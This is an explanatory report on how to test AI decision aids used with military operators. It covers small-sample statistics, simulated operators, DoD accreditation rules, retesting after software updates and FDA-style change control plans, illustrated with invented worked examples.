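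Operators are easier to add in batches. In the invented example with 300 cases, testers could look at the results after 12 operators and bring in the other 12 only if they had no answer. Using the ordinary threshold of 1.96 standard errors both times would raise the risk of a false pass from 2.5% to about 4%. With a stricter threshold of 2.18, the test would end at the halfway mark nearly 60% of the time if the real gain were 5 points. Power would fall from 84% to about 80%, but the test would use 17 operators on average instead of 24.

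Wojton, Medlin and colleagues found that recent defense testing had made too little use of such methods, and they report several practical obstacles. Test plans often fix the number and conditions of runs early. Scoring one event can take longer than the gap before the next, and the parties may disagree about the score. A military handbook on reliability testing also advises planners to schedule the longest test that might be needed, so the program would still have to reserve all 24 operators.

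Bayesian methods combine the new results with what testers knew before, expressed as a range of plausible values called a prior. Suppose an earlier trial of the invented aid suggested a gain of 4 points with a standard error of 4, and the six-operator test shows a gain of 5 points with a standard error of 3.5. Weighting each result by its precision gives a gain of 4.6 points with a standard error of 2.6. This combined estimate is more precise than either trial's alone, but its 95% range still just includes zero.

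A prior that is too strong can outweigh the test result. If a developer persuaded testers to start from a gain of 5 points with a standard error of 1, a test that found a 3-point loss would lower the estimated gain only to 4.4 points. In its guidance, DOT&E says testers must avoid priors so strong that they can learn almost nothing from the operational test. It also suggests that where testers already know how the basic system performs, they can concentrate the operational test on what changes when an operator is added. That would suit an AI aid with a long record of tests without an operator.

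Earlier data deserve less weight if the operators, the software or the conditions were different. Wojton and colleagues describe a case where combining data worked well, the Stryker family of ten vehicle types. Combining data across the types and both stages of testing gave tighter estimates of reliability, even for types that had no failures. This approach suits reliability because the vehicles share many parts, whereas two crews may have much less in common in how they treat an AI's advice.

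Simulators let crews face more scenarios, including some that can't be staged live. DOT&E credits the Joint Simulation Environment with making adequate operational testing of the F-35 fighter possible, because it could present dense threats that testers couldn't assemble in open air. But a simulator doesn't increase the number of operators, and with only six of them using the invented aid, statistical power would never exceed 58% however long they spent in the simulator. Simulated operators could enlarge the sample of operators only if they behaved like real ones. Testers also need some live trials to check that the simulator is realistic.

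### What an underpowered test can settle

Suppose the test with six operators and 100 vehicles finds a gain of 3 points from the invented aid. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +10 points, so the aid might be harmful or might help twice as much as hoped. Hillis and Schartz describe this as the situation to avoid, because the interval includes both negligible and important differences. Calculating the power afterwards doesn't help, because the interval already shows which differences the data can rule out.

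Sometimes an interval this wide is enough for a decision. If only a gain of at least 12 points would justify the aid's price, an interval that stops at 10 is a good reason to turn it down. If the test had found a loss of 9 points, the interval would run from about −16 to −2, and the official could reject the aid without a larger test.

A positive result from a small test needs more caution. Only a measured gain of at least 6.8 points would be statistically significant here, so if the true gain is 5 points, every significant result overstates it. An official who sees a gain of 9 points should expect a smaller one in the field, and should not cut the number of analysts because of the test result.

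The aid's interval of −4 to +10 does not meet a requirement that the lower end be above zero. Units would keep their current equipment while testers recruited more operators and applied a stricter threshold to account for the extra analysis. If some units can't wait, the official could issue the aid to a few of them as a recorded exception. Choosing those units at random would let testers compare them with the units still waiting and collect the evidence that the first test was too small to provide.

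## Using models of human performance to extend live tests

Testers can use simulated operators to learn more from a small live test, provided the simulations behave enough like real operators for the purpose. A live test of the invented vehicle aid might have only 12 analysts for a few days, while a computer can run a simulated operator thousands of times overnight.

### Simulating a job step by step

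A task-network model breaks a job into steps and gives each one a duration, a chance of error and a rule for what happens next. The Army's version is IMPRINT, the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool. Analysts take the figures from existing data, formulas or experts' estimates, and the program simulates the job many times with random variation. Because it doesn't require the actual hardware, Army analysts have used it to estimate how technologies that were still concepts would affect a tank crew's workload.

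In an invented model of the vehicle aid, the operator takes 10 seconds to judge an image, 3 to compare that judgment with the AI's label and 2 to enter an answer. If the judgment and the label differ, the operator spends another 30 seconds re-examining the image. The model assumes the same accuracy and reliance as the earlier team that scored 86.8% with no time limit, so the operator and the AI disagree on 26% of images.

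Suppose each answer is also due within 60 seconds of its image appearing. Images appear at 0, 20, 50 and 55 seconds, and the operator and the AI disagree on the first and third. The operator finishes the four images at 45, 60, 105 and 120 seconds. The fourth takes only 15 seconds of work, but its answer comes 65 seconds after the image appeared, so it is late.

If images arrive at random and the operator takes them in order, the results of long runs approach the figures below. For comparison, unaided operators take 20 seconds per image.

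| Average gap between images | Time operator is busy, with aid | Late answers, with aid | Correct and on time, with aid | Correct and on time, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 19% | 3% | 84.9% | 79.9% |
| 1 minute | 38% | 9% | 80.0% | 79.1% |
| 30 seconds | 76% | 44% | 50.5% | 66.5% |

The AI is equally accurate in every row, but at the fastest pace the aid seriously harms performance because images queue up while the operator deals with disagreements. The model doesn't let operators skip re-examinations, as real operators in a hurry probably would, so the 50.5% illustrates the risk but doesn't predict actual performance.

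IMPRINT can also estimate workload. *Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools* (Mitchell, 2000) describes an option that rates each task's visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor (physical movement) demands and adds the ratings for simultaneous tasks. Suppose re-examining an image has a cognitive rating of 5, answering the radio has a rating of 3, and the limit is 7. A radio call during a re-examination then brings the total to 8 and overloads the operator. The operator spends 13% of the time re-examining images at one image a minute and 26% at one every 30 seconds, so calls arriving at random times would cause overload twice as often at the faster pace. The analyst still has to decide how overload affects the operator's speed and accuracy.

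### Modeling the decision itself

In that network, reliance is a fixed number that the analyst types in. A cognitive architecture, a general theory of the mind written as a program, can make reliance change with experience. The best known is ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It has memories that fade with disuse and if-then rules that compete to control the next step. Each rule has a utility, which the program updates after seeing the result:

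new utility = old utility + learning rate × (reward − old utility)

Suppose a rule to adopt the AI's answer has a utility of 6, and a rule to keep the operator's own answer has a utility of 5. With a moderate amount of randomness in the choice, the simulated operator adopts the AI's answer 62% of the time. If the AI then makes a visible mistake (a reward of 0) and the learning rate is 0.2, the utility of adopting its answer falls to 4.8, and the chance of adopting the next one falls to 48%. This prediction assumes that operators find out when the AI is wrong, but in the field they often don't.

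*A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation* (Stevens, Fisher and Frame, 2023) describes using cognitive models to predict how people will perform. Software that divides tasks among a team could then check in advance whether taking a task away from a struggling member would help.

Signal-detection models need less theory. Testers use answers from live tests to estimate how well operators tell hostile vehicles from others and how far operators shift their cut-off for calling a vehicle hostile after each AI label. Testers can then calculate the expected score under different conditions, for example if hostile vehicles become rarer.

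A language model can also simulate the operator. The prompt describes the operator's training, the scene and the AI's advice, and the language model returns a decision. Repeating this with different descriptions produces a simulated group of operators. Researchers can train the model further on records of real people's choices.

### What the models can do for a test

Screening designs is the use of these models that takes the fewest resources. In the invented network, a display that cut each re-examination from 30 seconds to 15 would raise the aided score at the fastest pace from 50.5% to 74.6%, above the unaided score of 66.5%. The program would have good reason to build that display before recruiting any analysts.

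The same model can help testers choose which conditions to test live. The table suggests that the aid stops helping at about one image a minute. If units expect to work near that pace, testers should assign more of their scarce operators to it than to one image every two minutes, where the model predicts a clear benefit.

A model can also estimate performance between tested conditions. If live results match the model at gaps of 30 seconds and at gaps of two minutes, its figure for 90 seconds is probably reasonable. Interpolating between clear weather and thick fog is riskier, because an AI's output can change abruptly after a small change in its input. The Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers warns that existing validation methods can't cover conditions that have no live data and in which the system's behavior may be highly nonlinear.

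Finally, simulated operators with realistic differences in speed and skill can provide rough estimates of variance for deciding how large the live test should be. Those differences have to be measured in real people, for example in a pilot study.

### A model fitted to old reliance

None of these models can show by itself how operators will treat a new AI. In the invented network at one image a minute, the aided score is 80.0% because the analyst assumed, perhaps from a trial of an earlier aid, that operators adopt 60% of the AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If the rates for the new aid are 90% and 40%, the score is 85.0%, which meets the 85% threshold. If they are 30% and 80%, the score is 73.8%, which is worse than having no aid. Running the model more times would not narrow this range, because it comes from the assumed rates.

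Validation studies of task networks don't fill this gap. Hunn and Heuckeroth collected field data on the tasks of crews flying the Army's Shadow drone to build an IMPRINT model of the crews' workload. Wojciechowski (2004) checked a driving model in *Validation of improved research integration tool (IMPRINT) driving model for workload analysis*, published by the Army. Both studies concern how busy people are, not whether they will believe a machine's advice.

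Bartlett and McCarley's volunteers performed well below what a signal-detection model predicts for an ideal user of a yes-or-no aid. A model fitted to the volunteers' behavior would predict their performance more accurately, but it would describe how volunteers treat an aid when they have been told its accuracy.

Language models have had some success at predicting people's choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did. However, its predictions in the main comparison drew on each person's earlier choices in the same experiment, and testers have no such record for analysts who have never used the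 new aid.

Results from a military setting are less encouraging. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed considerably at a high level but differed significantly in individual actions. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' decisions.

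That last result matters for planning because how large a test must be depends on how much operators' gains differ. Suppose the invented aid raises accuracy by 5 points on average and real operators' gains have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, as in the earlier power calculation. If the gains of a language model's simulated operators had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, planners relying on them would expect a test with 12 operators and 300 cases to have 95% power, but its actual power would be about 66%.

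A model also leaves out whatever its builders didn't think of. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. The developers discovered the social and environmental causes only in the field, so a simulation written beforehand would probably have missed them.

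### What Pentagon rules require

The Department of Defense (DoD) requires verification, validation and accreditation of any simulation that supports its decisions. In its general policy, DoD (2024) defines verification as checking that a simulation matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation measures how accurately the simulation represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for a specific purpose. For the invented network, verification would confirm that every disagreement adds 30 seconds, and validation would show whether real analysts take that long. An official might then accredit the network for comparing displays but not for estimating accuracy.

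Stricter rules apply when simulated results replace live data that an operational test needs. Under DoD's manual for such cases (DoD, 2024), the operational test agency decides on accreditation. It must set the acceptance criteria, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate, at the start of the process. The validation plan must list the results that testers will compare and the conditions they will vary, and justify the amount of live data, for example with a power analysis.

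Testers are not allowed to validate a simulation with the data used to create, fit or train it. If they use 12 analysts to estimate how much analysts rely on the AI, they need different analysts to check the prediction. Where there are no live data, the manual allows alternatives such as expert review, but the lack of data may still prevent accreditation. The manual also allows extrapolation from physical laws or other well-established knowledge. This helps testers predict a camera's range, but no comparable law predicts whether an analyst will accept a label.

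The manual also requires estimates of systematic error, which doesn't shrink with more runs. A wrong assumption about reliance is one such error.

The rules specific to AI give operators less attention. The Department of Defense manual on testing AI calls for simulation to support tests of human-machine teaming. But its instruction on accrediting environments that mix live and simulated elements focuses on how faithfully they represent the system's performance and surroundings, and doesn't mention operators. A test agency could validate its simulated camera and weather in detail and still use a model of analysts that greatly overstates how much real ones trust the AI.

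Even a simulation that meets these rules may not be good enough yet. In February 2025 the Department of Defense guidebook said that simulations could make early tests more realistic but were "not yet ready for mission-informed testing" of AI, meaning tests under realistic mission conditions. It also said that simulations already accredited for conventional systems will probably need to be accredited again for AI. The most faithful simulations run the system's actual software, which the government may not have the rights to use. The department says the office behind the guidebook is nevertheless exploring "increased reliance" on simulation for testing AI.

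### Letting live results overrule the model

A defensible way to combine a model with live results starts before the live test, when testers record the model's prediction and a realistic margin of error. They also decide then how much weight the model will get and how large a disagreement with the live results will exclude it from the analysis.

Suppose the model predicts that the invented aid will raise accuracy by 6 points, with a standard error of 2 that includes doubt about reliance. The live test has a standard error of 2.1 points. The difference between the two results then has a standard error of √(2² + 2.1²) = 2.9 points, so a gap of more than 1.96 × 2.9, or about 5.7 points, counts as a conflict. If there is no conflict, the model gets a quarter of the weight that its standard error would normally earn:

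| | Live gain of 4 points | Live loss of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between model and live result | 2 points | 9 points |
| Conflict? | No | Yes |
| Estimate with the model at full weight | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Estimate with the model at quarter weight | +4.4 | −1.1 |
| Estimate under the agreed rule | +4.4 | −3.0 (live data only) |

In the right-hand column, full weight would have turned a measured loss into an apparent gain. The rule prevents this by dropping the model.

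In the left-hand column, the live result alone has a 95% interval from −0.1 to +8.1 points, which narrowly fails a requirement that the lower end be above zero. Adding the model at quarter weight changes the interval to +0.8 to +8.1 points, which passes. Because that pass would depend on a simulation, the acceptance criterion should apply to the live result alone. Testers can use the combined estimate to plan more trials or to describe conditions between those they tested.

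The conflict rule is also weak when the live test is small. With a live standard error of 4 points, the gap would have to exceed about 8.8 points before the rule excluded the model. Finding no conflict therefore does not validate the model, and it should keep its reduced weight.

Testers can learn more about a model by checking its individual predictions. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) includes methods for comparing simulated probabilities with yes-or-no test results. If the model gives operators a 90% chance of identifying each of 100 vehicles, they should identify about 90. If they identify only 75 but do better than predicted on harder vehicles, the overall average could still match even though the model is wrong about which vehicles operators struggle to identify. Testers should then stop using the model to choose conditions or fill gaps until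 they have corrected it and checked it against operators whose data were not used to correct it.

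## Retesting when the software changes

A joint result applies to the version of the software that operators used in the test, and developers may replace that version within weeks. A full trial of the invented vehicle aid, with 24 analysts to recruit and train, could easily take two months. If testers showed the analysts the same images with and without the aid, the break that FDA recommends for reader studies would alone take four weeks.

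### The 30-day goal

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) ordered its digital and AI office to agree a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables" the department to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, a primary criterion for buying models. The wording requires vendors to make this possible, but it doesn't require every unit to switch within 30 days.

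The strategy still puts pressure on testers. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and it sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could presumably waive the Pentagon's AI testing manual, which is only department policy, but it can't waive the operational test that federal law requires for the largest programs.

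The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay" but makes testing and evaluation mandatory. It sets no 30-day deadline for deploying new models. Agencies must ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so a vendor shouldn't be able to quietly replace the model behind an aid. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI.

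The Pentagon argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants to give operators AI, gather feedback within days and update the software faster than an enemy can adapt.

Delaying an update to test it can also lead to errors. In the earlier invented example, new camouflage netting cut aided operators' accuracy to 78%. Suppose a retrained version would bring it back to 86%, and a unit labels 1,000 vehicles a month. During a two-month trial, the unit would make 160 more errors than if it had received the update immediately. But if an untested update lowered accuracy by 3 points and nobody noticed for a year, the unit would make 360 more errors. Releasing an update quickly is easiest to justify when it repairs a large, known fault and the unit would soon notice any harm.

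In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) agree that the Pentagon needed to remove old barriers, but argue that it has not built the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. They describe both documents as requiring new models within a month, but neither text goes that far. Their stronger argument is that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then bypass it. They also expect fluent recommendations to make operators too deferential. A test with operators is the best way to find out which of these opposite failures a new model causes.

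They also report that in May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight. If each vendor released a new model every three months (an invented rate), testers would face 32 new models a year, far too many to give each a full trial.

### How a better version can lower the joint score

Suppose analysts have learned that the invented vehicle aid is reliable by day but poor at night, so they follow it by day and trust their own eyes at night. An update then makes the AI much better at night and slightly worse by day. If the analysts keep their old habits, the results are:

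| | Old AI alone | New AI alone | Analysts with old AI | Analysts with new AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day (80% of vehicles) | 95% | 91% | 95% | 91% |
| Night (20% of vehicles) | 70% | 96% | 78% | 78% |
| Overall | 90% | 92% | 91.6% | 88.4% |

The AI's performance has improved by 2 points, but the team's has fallen by 3.2. The analysts now follow the AI where it has become worse and ignore it where it has improved.

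Bansal, Nushi and colleagues introduced this problem in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) and tested it with online workers. The workers played a game in which they labeled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead get the correct answer from a computer, but they earned nothing for doing so. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its answers would break even. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

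After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a version whose errors were a subset of the old ones, for example only small blue squares, and they did better than before. Others got a version that erred on objects Marvin used to get right, and they did worse than if they had received no update, because they had to learn a new pattern.

The workers found out after every object whether Marvin had been right, but military analysts often don't get that feedback, so they might take much longer to adjust to a new version. But they may also never have learned the old version's weaknesses well, so they would have fewer habits to unlearn.

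Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

Suppose that, among 1,000 vehicles, both versions of the invented aid are right on 846, only the old one on 54, only the new one on 74, and neither on 26. The new version is right on 846 of the 900 vehicles the old one got right, so compatibility is 94%.

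The score is less reassuring than it sounds, because with versions that are 90% and 92% accurate it cannot fall below about 91%. Bansal and colleagues write that it is 0 if all of the new version's errors are new, but by their own formula it is 0 only if the new version fails on everything the old one got right. Testers should therefore also report the number of new errors, which here is 54 of the new version's 80.

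Ordinary retraining can produce very incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version always had a larger area under the ROC curve, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. An aid already in service would have been trained on far more than 200 examples, so updates would probably change its predictions less.

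Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing the new version during training for errors on cases that the old version got right. In these experiments, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, while very high compatibility reduced it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the update to each user, which gave a better trade-off between compatibility and accuracy on average, though the gain varied widely between users. Personalizing a military aid would require more testing, because 50 crews with their own versions would need 50 sets of tests.

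### Three levels of retest

A program can't run a full trial for every update, but it can match the size of the test to the size of the change. If operators see the same output from both versions on 99% of vehicles, and react to it in the same way, their accuracy can't change by more than one percentage point, which is within the 2-point non-inferiority margin used earlier for the invented aid. The share of cases on which the versions disagree is therefore a good first trigger for retesting. Testers can measure it easily by running both versions on thousands of recordings, without knowing the correct answers.

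A scheme for the invented aid might look like this:

| Trigger | Automated tests only | Replay to an operator panel | Full trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of vehicles on which the label changes | Under 1% overall and under 3% in every condition | Up to 15% overall | Over 15% overall |
| Dangerous errors, such as calling a bus hostile | No new ones | Some new ones, but no more in total | More in total |
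| Display | Unchanged | New wording, colors or confidence scores | The AI's answer appears at a different stage, or the AI hides images |
| Task, operators and their authority | Unchanged | Unchanged | Any change |

If more than one row applies, the most demanding test is required. The limit for each condition matters because a small overall change can hide a large change in one condition. If 5% of vehicles appear in snow and all the changed labels are in snow, a 1% change overall is a 20% change in snow.

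Automated regression tests rerun stored cases with known answers to check that an update has not broken anything. They would usually be enough for a security patch or a change that makes the software run faster. Testers should also check that the AI's answers arrive no later than before.

Retraining on new images would often require a panel of perhaps 12 analysts, who judge stored cases with each version. The update in the day-and-night example changes 12.8% of labels, so it would need the panel. On a random sample of vehicles, the panel would have to detect a 3.2-point fall in accuracy. On only the vehicles where the two versions disagree, the same fall would be 25 points, which a few analysts could detect much more easily. Testers should also include vehicles on which the versions agree, to keep the task realistic and to see whether the update has changed how analysts treat the AI in general.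 They can then weight the results for the two groups by how often each occurs in practice.

The panel must include analysts who have used the old version for weeks. Newcomers have no habits for the update to disrupt, so a panel of newcomers could miss the problem. The analysts should also get the same notice and training about the update that units will get, even if that is only a one-page note.

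To pass, the new version must be non-inferior to the last version that passed a test with operators. Testers should also count label changes from that version. If they compared each update only with the one before it, ten updates that each changed 0.9% of labels could together change up to 9% without a test with operators. If the panel's result is unclear, testers can add analysts in planned batches or move to a full trial.

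A panel test might take two weeks with a standing list of analysts and a library of stored cases, so most retrained versions could reach units within 30 days. A completely new frontier model would probably need a full trial. Units could still use the new model for drafting or experiments within 30 days, while the vehicle aid kept its old one.

Counting changed labels is harder with generative AI, which may word the same advice differently each time. Testers would have to compare the recommended actions instead of the text. They should also run the old version twice on the same cases to see how often its recommendations differ. If they differ in 4% of cases, a 5% difference between the old and new versions is little evidence that the update changed the recommendations.

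### Monitoring and going back

Some problems will appear only after fielding. The rate at which operators reject the AI's answers is the easiest thing to monitor, but it can mislead. In the day-and-night example, analysts reject the AI only at night, when they go by their own judgment. If the analysts' and the AI's errors are independent, the update cuts rejections from about 7.8% of vehicles to 4.8%, because the AI is now usually right at night. A commander might see this drop as a success, even though accuracy has fallen by 3.2 points.

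Monitoring therefore needs cases with known answers. Each analyst could label 25 vehicles from stored images a month as a drill, kept separate from real operations so that no one acts on a test image. The program could also run the old version in the background for the first few weeks and have experts examine a sample of the vehicles the two versions label differently.

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, plans to support some of this. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office commits to working with industry to build diagnostics into software and to drawing on data from the operational use of early releases.

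A program also needs a way to return to the earlier version. Before release, it should decide what result triggers a return, such as a drill average more than 3 points below the accepted result, and who can order it. The contract should guarantee that the old version stays installed or available from the vendor. Going back is also an update, because operators may have adapted to the new version. They need to know when it happens and which weaknesses have returned.

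### Replaying sonar recordings to submarine crews

The Navy has used a method much like the operator panel for its submarines' sonar. A-RCI (Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion) processes sound from a submarine's sensors and displays it to operators, who have to notice the enemy. A new software build arrives about every two years. *Assessing Submarine Sonar Performance Using Statistically Designed Tests* (Khoury, Clutter and Lillard, 2015) reports that a decade of tests at sea had not shown a statistically significant improvement from any new build. No sea test compared two builds, and the conditions were impossible to control.

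Their institute, IDA, therefore proposed a larger laboratory test. Navy operators sat at a copy of the sonar console and watched recordings of real encounters between submarines, processed by either the 2009 or the 2011 build. Over 120 runs, the test measured how long operators took to detect a submarine after its signal became available. Some recordings contained no target, to check for false alarms.

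The median detection time was 46% shorter with the 2011 build, and the improvement did not depend on the type of submarine or how loud it was. A 95% interval for the reduction, calculated from the published results, is about 20% to 64%. This interval may be too narrow because the analysis adjusted for operators' experience but otherwise treated repeated runs by the same operator, or on the same recording, as independent.

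The Navy repeated the comparison for the next build in December 2016, with 20 operators and 60 recordings. Operators again detected and classified submarines faster, according to DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial Off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI) for AN/BQQ-10(V) Sonar*. But DOT&E could not tell how much this would matter on a mission, because a crew can't maneuver in response to a recording. It later advised the Navy to keep using the laboratory comparison as a supplement to tests at sea.

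These tests are good evidence that a modest panel with stored cases can detect a large difference between versions. They are weaker evidence that it would detect a drop of 2 or 3 points, and none of the published comparisons involved a build that made operators perform worse.

The sonar program's main weakness was that the Navy installed most builds before it had finished testing them. DOT&E found that results for the 2009 build came too late to influence the 2011 build. Submarines began to receive the 2017 and 2019 builds in August 2019 and November 2020, but the laboratory test of both started only in January 2022, according to DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)*. Connection problems between two laboratories then delayed the test, and by the end of that fiscal year there was too little data to judge either build.

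If a panel test can slip by more than two years when builds are two years apart, it could easily miss a 30-day deadline. The tiered scheme would need a rule that no update reaches units until it has passed the required test, with a recorded exception for urgent fixes. The laboratory needed about 12 hours to switch between builds, so a program should rehearse returning to an old version rather than assume it will be quick.

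### Agreeing on changes in advance

Makers of medical AI face the same conflict, because a significant change to a device normally needs new permission from the FDA. In 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without asking again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, how the maker will develop, test and release them, and their benefits and risks.

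Under FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance, the plan should contain a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner, and the device must keep its intended use. The maker sets the acceptance criteria in advance. If a change fails them, or the maker departs from the agreed method, the maker will probably need to file a new submission before releasing the change. The plan should also cover how users will learn about updates and, where appropriate, how the maker will monitor the device in real use.

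Most of this would transfer well to the tiered scheme. The official who accepts the invented aid could approve the triggers, the panel's design and the pass mark at the same time, so nobody would have to negotiate them under pressure when an update arrives. FDA's rules also guard against gradual drift in one situation. A maker that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one that has a plan must compare it with the version FDA authorized before any changes under that plan.

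The guidance does not require a new reader study for every update. A maker may propose a smaller set of tests than the original if it can justify the difference, so an aid that first passed tests with readers might later be changed based on algorithm tests alone. A military plan should state which changes require retesting with operators.

Enforcement would also be weaker at the Pentagon. A medical device that departs from its plan can be illegal to sell, and the FDA can have it seized. A military retest plan would usually be department policy, so the Barrier Removal Board could waive it. Officials could make the plan harder to bypass by writing it into the contract and requiring a written reason for each waiver. The AI strategy gives them one reason to do so, because it bases future funding mainly on measures of use and mission impact, and a program that had skipped its panel tests would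 have usage figures but little evidence that its updates had helped.
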